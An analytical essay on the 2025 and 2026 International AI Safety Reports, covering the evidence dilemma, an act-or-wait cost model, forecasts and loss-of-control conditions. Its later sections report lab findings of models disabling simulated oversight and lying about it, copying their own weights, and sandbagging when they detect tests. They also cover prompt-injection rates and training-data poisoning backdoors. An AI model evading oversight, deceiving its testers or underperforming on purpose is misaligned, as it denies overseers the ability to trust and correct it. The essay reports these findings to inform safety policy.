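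As in the interim report, the section on future progress does not estimate when AI will reach human level. It also gives no survey results or forecasts from experts, although the report does include numbers about the future where there was a trend to extend, as in its projection of compute to 2030.

### The chair's note on o3

Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, the successor to o1. Bengio responded with a two-page note at the front of the report.

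According to the note, o3 beat many human experts on some of the field's hardest tests. On one abstract reasoning test, Bengio wrote, it achieved a result that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate, particularly through inference scaling. He also wanted more research on how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development.

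He cautioned that OpenAI had published nothing about how o3 performed in the real world, especially on open-ended tasks, and that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

Inference scaling makes a model more expensive to use, but Bengio mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. An experiment that cost over $370 with o1 would have cost less than $10 with R1, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*.

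The note added new facts, but the report's analysis stayed the same. The main text still described three possible speeds of progress as supported by the evidence, although a reader who accepted the note should have considered slow progress less likely than before. Bengio did not say how much less likely. The report marks several passages that the note affected with a dagger, including those on future progress and the evidence dilemma. The section on loss of control has no dagger, even though the note lists loss of control among the risks for which o3 might matter. Someone who read only that section would have learned that the relevant capabilities had made "modest" advances, but not that a stronger model had since appeared.

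The report was published 55 days after writing ended, about as long as outside experts get to review the first draft of an IPCC report. That is extremely fast for a scientific review, but it was still too slow. Bengio could add a note quickly because he had the final say on the text, but reassessing every risk in the light of o3 would have meant going back to the writers, the panel and the reviewers, and by then another model might have come out. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this problem as the reason for publishing the first Key Update between annual editions, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

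### How readers received it

The press and officials told the public quite different things about the disagreement. Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* listed humanity "losing control of its own creation" alongside mass unemployment and terrorism in its first sentence, then said that experts differed on how likely or imminent the worst outcomes were. It quoted the finding that some experts thought such risks were decades away while others expected serious harm much sooner. In the 2025 Report, that sentence also covers hacking, biological attacks and job losses, so it does not show how experts divided on loss of control alone. Seoighe, however, used loss of control as his example when he described the same split to Silicon Republic, and said that much of the disagreement had been about how far and how quickly such risks might develop.

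The UK government's press release for the launch, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, mentioned neither loss of control nor o3. Officials had emphasised the lack of universal agreement among experts in May 2024, but now they emphasised "widespread agreement" that understanding AI better should be a top priority. On the pace of progress, they said only that capabilities could advance "at varying speeds". Peter Kyle, the UK's science secretary, and Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, acknowledged the disagreement in their joint foreword, but a journalist who relied on the press release would not have learned that some experts considered loss of control likely.

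The law firm Gilbert + Tobin paid more attention to the science. Its *Final report of the IPCC of AI* set out the argument over whether AI systems reason or memorise, and suggested that o3 might change people's minds.

Published criticism of these passages is scarce. The clearest charge of alarmism is still Seoighe's complaint that the interim report could make the future seem hopeless. The 2025 Report never mentions him, but one of its key findings reads like a reply. It acknowledges that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and answers that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. The report also explains that it concentrates on risks because of its purpose, and that AI's benefits are vast but outside its scope. Seoighe made a similar point to Silicon Republic, describing the task as working out what could go wrong.

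No prominent critic is known to have called the passages too mild, though there was a case for saying so. A worried reader could object that the report gave equal prominence to the views that loss of control is implausible and that it is likely, and that it set passive loss of control aside mainly because few researchers had studied it. Both a worried reader and a sceptic could object that the report did not give the number of experts who held each view.

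## The 2025 debate over whether thin evidence is a reason to act or to wait

The 2025 Report left ministers to decide what to do about dangers that some experts expected soon and others thought were decades away. It calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Measures taken early on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared and might even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for example if AI capabilities leap suddenly.

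The dilemma is worst for risks that appear quickly. The writers give the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A university that waited for a good study would have faced widespread cheating before the study was finished. While the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers also cannot be sure whether a risk will emerge or already has.

The International AI Safety Report does not tell governments whether it is worse to act too soon or wait too long, but it mentions two approaches that companies and governments were developing and that "may reduce this dilemma".

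### Two partial ways out

Under one approach, a government or company decides in advance which measures will apply when new evidence of a risk appears. The publication Transformer gives the example of a model found to be capable of giving terrorists useful advice. The developer could then release the model only if it reliably withheld that advice even from determined users, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to obtain a copy. These rules would apply only once there was evidence of the capability. People who disagree about when AI will develop it can still agree on the response.

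This works only if someone notices the capability early enough to respond. The International AI Safety Report says that existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that companies often share little about a model before releasing it widely.

The other approach requires developers to provide evidence that a new model is safe before they release it. Thin evidence then counts against developers, whereas under a trigger it allows them to carry on.

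Nobody knew how to produce strong evidence of safety. The 2025 Report describes no training method that reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs, and users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. A government that demanded strong proof would in practice have banned new models. Accepting weak proof would have added paperwork with little benefit.

Rules about release also don't cover what companies do with a model before releasing it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. She argued that extra barriers to release would not address those risks and would lengthen the time in which companies have advanced models that independent experts cannot examine.

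### How much evidence a law should need

Researchers were already arguing over whether to act on thin evidence before the 2025 Report came out. In September 2024, during a dispute over an AI safety bill in California, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", though they defined neither phrase. They feared that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks.

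The 17 researchers still wanted public investment in research on risks, more transparency from developers and an early warning system for dangerous capabilities. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to suitable policy responses. Like the triggers in the 2025 Report, this would let people agree on a response without agreeing on how likely they were to need it.

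The main reply came in February 2025, a few weeks after the 2025 Report. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. In their view, the existing research is a biased sample of the facts about AI, for several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
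- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can spot an openly racist answer more easily than a subtle bias in how a model associates words.
- An unprecedented disaster leaves no record in advance. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.
- Technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers.

A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to keep neglecting the same kinds of risk. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does for food), from process regulation, which limits how they do it (as a requirement for nutrition labels does). They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to introduce process regulation, because process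 regulation produces the missing information.

They list 15 measures of this kind, such as registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the UK only one, its safety institute.

Documentation is central to the proposal. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, companies may never write some evidence down, so waiting will not produce it.

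Casper and colleagues consider the objection that their proposals would burden developers. They answer that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They accept that the information could lead to stricter laws later, but only if policymakers found it persuasive. These answers are reasonable, but the paper gives no cost estimates, and an independent risk assessment costs a company far more than a registration form.

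The two groups disagreed less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence only for policies that would be hard to undo, and Casper and colleagues accepted that thin evidence might justify delaying restrictions. They differed mostly over transparency. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study first of which models the rules should cover and how much developers should disclose, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted governments to start requiring disclosure. Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had company ties.

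The positions had moved closer still by July 2025, when 20 scholars, including most of the original group, published a new version of the argument in the journal *Science*, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). They did not repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard. They named the evidence dilemma and concluded that policymakers should not stay idle, because policy can itself speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give legal protection to outside researchers. They also warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

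### Resilience instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disagreed more fundamentally with those who wanted to prepare for losing control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in April 2025, they argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

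They call a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, so more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

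Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They argue that an AI system would have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major decisions, so a dangerous one would fail early. They regard AI deception as an important engineering problem and say that AI can also help to detect it. Their argument about early failure depends on a system's early behaviour being a good guide to its later behaviour. The 2026 Report describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes that harder to assume.

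The essay opposes nonproliferation, the two authors' term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on models anyone can download. They expect such policies to concentrate the market in a few companies, so that one flaw could affect a huge number of users at once. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Their suggestions include better technical expertise in government, incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

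Most of these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. But "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that one part of its plan, promoting competition and openly released models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The paper still recommends this part, but cautiously, and with governments preparing to change course if necessary. A policymaker who finds loss of control plausible would need to reject that part of the plan.

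In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that governments can set "speculative" risks apart and give them a lower priority. It also rejects the view that we should prepare only for sufficiently immediate risks. LawAI, a legal think tank, also argues for starting early, on the practical ground that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI.

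Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against simply waiting. Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that policymakers who fail to invest heavily in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures later. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, one of its objections to extraordinary interventions is that they restrict activity because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. Resilience also means spending money on harms that have not happened yet, but it restricts fewer people.

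Several people in this debate had worked on the 2025 Report. Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani were in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. In all, seven of the 2024 article's 17 authors contributed to the Report. Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are not listed as contributors, although Krueger worked at Mila, Bengio's institute. Researchers who had helped write the same summary of the science could reach quite different conclusions about policy, and a better summary would probably not have made them agree.

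### An act-or-wait calculation

A simple model can show what they disagree about. Suppose a government is considering one measure against one possible risk, and can either act now or wait for clear evidence. The model uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the risk is real.
- *H* is the harm if it is real and nobody does anything.
- *e* is the share of the harm that timely action prevents.
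- *c* is the cost of the measure.
- *q* is the chance that clear evidence arrives in time, if the risk is real.

We assume that late evidence prevents no harm and that the government never gets a false alarm. The table shows the total cost, including the harm, in each case.

| What happens | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not real | *c* | 0 |
| The risk is real and evidence arrives in time | *c* + (1 − *e*)*H* | *c* + (1 − *e*)*H* |
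| The risk is real and evidence does not arrive in time | *c* + (1 − *e*)*H* | *H* |

If the evidence arrives in time, both choices cost the same, because the government that waited now pays for the measure and gets the full benefit. In the other two cases, waiting saves *c*. The probability of this is 1 − *pq*. But if the risk is real and the evidence does not come, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*), waiting means suffering harm of *eH* that the government could have prevented. Acting now is therefore better on average when

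*c*(1 − *pq*) < *peH*(1 − *q*).

As an example with invented numbers, if *p* is 0.05, *e* is 0.3 and *H* is £100 billion, acting now prevents an average of £1.5 billion of harm. If the measure costs £0.1 billion, the government should wait only if *q*, the chance of getting clear evidence in time, is above about 0.94. If the measure costs £1 billion, that threshold falls to about 0.34.

Even with the same risk and the same evidence, whether a measure is justified therefore depends heavily on its cost. This supports the view, which both Bommasani's and Casper's groups held in some form, that an expensive restriction needs stronger evidence than a cheap reporting rule. It makes little sense to ask whether the evidence on AI risk is good enough for "regulation" in general.

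Timelines affect the answer through *q*. An expert who expects very rapid progress also expects researchers to have less time to find the evidence, and so has a stronger case for acting now, even if their estimate of *p* is no higher than anyone else's.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is disagreement about *p*. The next table keeps the other invented numbers and shows how high *q* must be for waiting to be the better choice.

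| Chance that the risk is real | Measure costs £0.1 billion | Measure costs £1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | Waiting always wins |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

If everyone thinks there is an even chance of getting clear evidence in time, people who put the risk anywhere from 1 to 20 percent should all support the cheap measure. They will disagree about the expensive one, which is worth adopting at 20 percent but not at 1 or 5 percent. A minister who is told only that "some experts" consider a risk likely can't tell which row of the table to use.

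Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise. In their Knight Institute essay, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because we have neither the similar past events that car insurers use nor the precise model that poker players use. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a precise answer from the formula. But a government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to act or wait, and its choice will make sense only for some values of *p*.

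The model also assumes that the measure works. The 2026 Report warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions or even do harm. Suppose the measure has a one-in-five chance of increasing the harm by 20 percent and otherwise prevents 30 percent of it, as before. The average value of *e* falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and at a cost of £1 billion, acting now can at best break even with waiting. Companies and officials also organise their work around a law once it exists, so a government may keep paying for it after the risk turns out not to be real.

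*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, argues that experts disagree about both when transformative AI will arrive and which measures would be appropriate. A government might be sure that a danger is real and still not know which law would reduce it.

We also assumed that acting late prevents no harm, which favours early action. If late action prevented half as much harm as timely action, at the same cost, the £1 billion measure would never be worth taking early. This is one way to understand the case for resilience. A society that can respond well to surprises loses less by waiting, although it has to pay for that ability in advance.

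Lastly, even if acting now is better than waiting, it might still be a poor choice if the same £1 billion would prevent more harm elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor mention pandemic prevention, which critics have long said governments severely underfund.

### Why funding research differs from regulating

So far we have treated *q* as fixed, but governments can raise it by paying for research. For example, they might fund better tests for dangerous capabilities, or studies of whether AI systems deceive users outside the laboratory.

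With a 5 percent chance that the risk is real and a *q* of 0.5, waiting on the £1 billion measure has an average total cost of £4.275 billion, compared with £4.5 billion for acting now. A research programme that raised *q* to 0.6 would cut the average cost of waiting by £145 million. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to that much for the research, even though it is right not to pass the law yet. Someone who puts the chance at only 1 percent should still be willing to pay up to £29 million, although they would never support the law on these numbers.

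Uncertainty can be a good reason to fund research even when it is not a good enough reason to legislate. Research restricts nobody, and it may find that there is no danger or show which measures would work. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but they see research funding as an area where compromise is healthy. They want more of that funding to go to questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They also recommend evidence synthesis, which the International AI Safety Report does, as a way to reduce or at least clarify the uncertainty.

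Much of the relevant information is inside AI companies, which limits what funding can achieve. According to Bengio and his co-writers, evaluators often need more time and more direct access to models than companies give them. A grant cannot buy access that a company refuses to provide. This strengthens the case for process rules, because a duty to disclose information can raise *q* where funding alone cannot.

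The evidence must also be clear to the people who have to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that research can show whether a speculative risk is real, but they expect the differences between the two camps to persist and consider expert consensus unlikely. If they are right about the camps, *q* may be low however much governments spend, because the two sides will interpret new findings differently.

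### Research as a substitute for action

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They describe this pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies emphasised doubts about the science and argued that it was too early to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

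The comparison has limits, because tobacco companies were disputing harm that was already happening, whereas researchers had only indirect evidence that anyone might lose control of AI. Many of the people asking for better evidence about AI are academics with nothing obvious to gain from delay. Tobacco companies exploited calls for more research, but that does not mean the call for better evidence about AI is mistaken.

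Even a sincere government can make this error. Suppose that *q* in the invented example is only 0.2, so the £1 billion measure is worth taking now. Acting costs £4.5 billion on average, and waiting costs £4.71 billion. The government funds research instead of acting, which raises *q* to 0.3 and reduces the average cost of waiting to £4.565 billion. Ministers could correctly claim that the research had made the country safer, but the country would still be £65 million worse off than if they had acted, even before paying for the research.

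Research spending is also politically easy, whatever it does to *q*, and researchers can nearly always find another question to study.

Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint would offer some protection. A government that funds research instead of passing a law could state which findings would lead it to legislate, and set a date by which it will decide even if the results are still unclear. The UK government had done neither when it put off its AI law in February 2024.

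## How the updates of late 2025 and the February 2026 report changed the treatment of uncertainty

When o3 made parts of the 2025 Report out of date before publication, Bengio could only add a note at the front. Later that year he and the writers began issuing Key Updates, short supplements on the subjects that had changed most since January. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In his foreword to the first, which the UK government published, Bengio writes that the field can change significantly within months and "sometimes weeks".

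### What the Key Updates added

By October, developers were getting many of their biggest gains after a model's initial training, by rewarding it for solving problems correctly and letting it use more computing power on each answer. Several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-written questions, the best score rose from under 5 percent for models released in early 2024 to about 26 percent in August 2025.

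AI did much worse in realistic settings. The best agents completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks in customer service simulations, and 30 percent in a simulated software firm. Studies of programmers conflicted. With AI, developers at large companies completed 26 percent more tasks, but 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19 percent longer. Experts could therefore accept the same test scores but disagree about what they meant for the pace of progress.

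The first Key Update has a short section on "monitoring and controllability" but none on loss of control. The section describes a few studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, for example by deliberately doing badly. The update says this might raise the risk of people losing control of AI after deployment. But most of the evidence came from laboratories, and the update does not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

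The first Key Update gives a probability range for one prediction about cyberattacks. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had predicted that AI would "almost certainly" (95 to 100 percent) make attacks more effective by 2027. The IPCC uses similar calibrated language, but the Key Update borrowed this wording from a government agency and did not adopt the practice for its own judgements.

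The second Key Update, also a UK government publication, describes safeguards that were improving but still easy to get around. Developers had made their models more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially written inputs to bypass a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Researchers found that 250 malicious documents in the training data could be enough to make a model behave in unwanted ways when given a specific trigger. Developers had also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, but users could restore it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

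At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Many of these set advance triggers for extra protections, an approach to the evidence dilemma that the 2025 Report had mentioned. But the companies had no clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable. The writers also reported "significant disagreement" about whether existing approaches were sufficient, again without saying who or how many disagreed.

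Some companies had already acted on incomplete evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model in 2025 with extra protections because they could not rule out through testing that it would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 even though it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for them.

### Only "emerging risks"

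The 2026 Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped several subjects that the 2025 Report covered, including bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

Bengio gives two reasons for the decision in his foreword, and says it followed extensive consultation. He thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and he wanted to avoid duplicating other work, including that of the UN Panel, which would consider broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, had wanted more on human rights in 2024, and the decision moved the Report further from that.

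The narrower scope also made the Report look more uncertain. Bengio and colleagues write that they concentrated on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest". They kept some subjects with solid evidence, such as fraud with AI-generated voices and images, but left out bias and privacy, where researchers had been documenting harms for years. A minister who compared the two editions might conclude that the evidence on AI risk had weakened, when the writers had only stopped covering some of the best-documented risks.

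### Why the United States is missing

The 2025 Report listed the US Department of Commerce among the bodies that nominated panel members. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations on the panel, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU, but no American nominee.

Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to support the new edition, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Both Key Updates still gave the number of countries on the panel as 30, which fits his account.

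Nobody has established the reason. The US government may have objected to the content, or it may have been avoiding international agreements in general, having left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

No government approves the Report's text, so the refusal did not affect the findings or the work of the many American researchers who helped write it. OpenAI, which had not been a reviewer in 2025, was among the companies that commented on the draft. But the refusal was probably the most serious disagreement any government had had with the project, and the Report does not record it. Like its predecessor, the Report lists no annex of differing views in its contents.

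### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2025 Report had said only that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. For the new edition, the writers worked with the OECD on four scenarios for what AI would be able to do in 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How this could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Existing methods reach their limits, or investment falls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
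| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Scaling continues but brings smaller gains | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators, completing many computer-based tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep improving AI | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
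| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though mostly not at physical ones | Major breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases the scenarios on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. It also describes eight variations, including a superintelligence and a "forgetful AI" that cannot retain what it learns. The 2026 Report presents only the four main scenarios.

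The scenarios are more useful than the three speeds in the 2025 Report because readers can check them against events. For example, if AI agents are completing month-long projects in 2029, progress has not stalled. Officials can also ask what a policy would achieve in each scenario without deciding which one to believe.

But Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They say the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them, which would be true of a scenario with a 3 percent chance. The four boxes are also about equal in length, so readers could easily assume the outcomes are about equally likely. Bengio and colleagues say there is little consensus on which path is most likely, but write in their introduction that "most experts" expect AI to keep improving. If so, most experts must consider the first scenario less likely than the other three combined, and the scenario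 section would have been a good place to say so.

The OECD's scenarios are also not an independent check on the Report. The two agree partly because many of the same people worked on both. Hobbs and colleagues thank Bengio, both of the Report's lead writers and several of its senior advisers for their contributions.

### Forecasts with numbers

Unlike the earlier editions, the 2026 Report includes experts' forecasts in its section on future progress. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from generalists who have forecast accurately before. In the median scenario, experts expected AI to use 7.4 percent of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would answer 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027 and 75 percent of them by 2030.

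The forecast that matters most for the dispute over timelines comes from a pilot study that the institute ran with METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters" took part. Superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2 percent in a year of a US government forecasting tournament or were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a continuing survey by the institute, earlier research found that these forecasters stayed accurate for several years. That research covered geopolitical questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI.

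METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. It measured progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR relied on the judgement of an imaginary panel of experts to compare models too different for any single test.

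| Median probability | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of progress in two | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events for society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than people. This was almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate, while the experts hardly changed theirs. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under this assumption, without specifying that these were the superforecasters.

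This result was useful because it identified an observation that might settle an argument. AI outperforming people on the day-long tasks in an existing benchmark would not have settled it, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

However, the study's two medians came from only 18 people, while the survey by Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents. One median was based on eight answers, which makes it the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one person's change of mind can shift it noticeably. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR acknowledges that they did not represent AI experts in general. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of a thousand or more, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The 2026 Report calls the study a pilot, but the passage does not say how many people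 took part.

### Two figures for computing power

The 2026 Report gives two very different figures for the growth of computing power. According to the summary of its section on future capabilities, the power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. According to the section itself, that power has been growing about fivefold a year and would reach roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if that rate continued.

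They do not explain the difference, but the number of years probably accounts for it. Fivefold annual growth gives 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 after three years and 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 after five. The end of 2025 to the end of 2030 is five years, so the higher figure fits the stated trend. The lower figure may cover a different period, or it may be a more cautious forecast, since growth of about 2.6-fold a year would produce a 125-fold increase in five years.

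A third figure in the Report, a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 in 2023 to the largest training runs of 2030, also appeared in the previous edition. It matches the fourfold annual growth that the writers assumed then. At fivefold growth, the increase over seven years would be about 78,000-fold.

The efficiency figures have a similar problem. Better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year. According to Bengio and colleagues, if progress continues at the top of this range, the requirement could fall by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But a sixfold improvement each year for four years would reduce it by a factor of about 1,300.

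Anyone who used these numbers to plan electricity supply or set a legal threshold for computing power would get very different answers depending on which page they used. The report also raised its estimate of the electricity needed for the largest training run in 2030, from 1–5 gigawatts in the 2025 edition to 4–16 gigawatts. It still projected enough power and chips for growth to continue until 2030, provided that investors kept paying. The computing power to train a leading model already cost about $500 million, and the report projected a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

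### Measuring progress by the length of a task

In January 2025, the writers had no agreed way to say how fast "extremely rapid" progress was. The 2026 Report makes much more use of the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Researchers assembled 170 research and software tasks and measured each by how long it takes a skilled person.

The best systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year before. They succeeded half the time on tasks of a little over two hours. Models that succeeded half the time on tasks of two and a half hours succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks.

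The choice of success rate can therefore easily make AI sound more or less capable. The Report's list of key developments uses the half-hour figure. The Office of the Chair's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says that AI could complete some software tasks that take people "multiple hours". Both are accurate, but a business that needs reliable work would care about the shorter figure, and might need a success rate well above 80 percent.

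The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio and colleagues expected that, if this continued, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The OECD's "progress continues" scenario, which has AI doing month-long tasks in 2030, can fit the same trend because the time horizon would grow so much during that year. Starting from 30 minutes in October 2025, it would reach 78 hours, or about ten working days, in January 2030 and 232 hours, or nearly six working weeks, that December.

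Progress may already have been faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. According to the first Key Update, the time horizon at 50 percent success had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, while the trend would have taken it to only about an hour. One year of data is limited evidence, but METR has since reported faster growth, with a doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026.

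The measure is a limited guide to the whole economy. The test tasks mostly involve software and have clear instructions, without the missing information and competing demands of an ordinary job. The writers found few projections for other kinds of work.

### Three conditions for loss of control

The 2025 Report had divided active loss of control into two questions, whether AI would gain the necessary capabilities and whether it would use them. In section 2.2.2 of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, so that a severe loss of control now requires all of the following:

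- AI systems have capabilities that would let them undermine human control.
- They have a propensity, or tendency, to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
- People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

Governments have more influence over the last condition than over the other two. They can restrict what AI systems may be connected to, even if nobody knows how to train a system with reliably safe goals.

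The three conditions are more likely to occur together than they would be by chance, because businesses will want to give the most capable systems the most access, and a capable system may be better at hiding a dangerous tendency. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

The new edition lists seven relevant capabilities instead of ten. Deception, persuasion and self-replication are among those that remain. AI development, offensive cyber capabilities and general research no longer have their own entries, although the edition describes its list as a selection and mentions cyberattacks elsewhere in the section.

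Laboratory tests showed "early signs" of several of these capabilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to another server. But models could not yet reliably complete important steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents still lost track of long tasks. Loss of control would require several such capabilities to work together for a long time in the real world, which no existing system could manage.

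The evidence on propensity was harder to interpret. In many of these experiments, researchers set up the situation to see whether a model could be made to misbehave, so the results do not show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. People might also direct an AI system to escape control. The writers suggest that users who become attached to an AI system may want to free it from restrictions, a motive that the growth of AI companion apps makes more plausible.

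Bengio put more weight on the new evidence when speaking to journalists than the Report did. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he describes several concerns as "only theoretical until this year" and says that people cannot be in total denial about them. The Report's phrase "early signs" leaves open whether the signs will lead to anything.

### When models recognise a test

The biggest change in the evidence on loss of control concerned the tests used to evaluate models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test of alignment and considered whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on a dangerous skill when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

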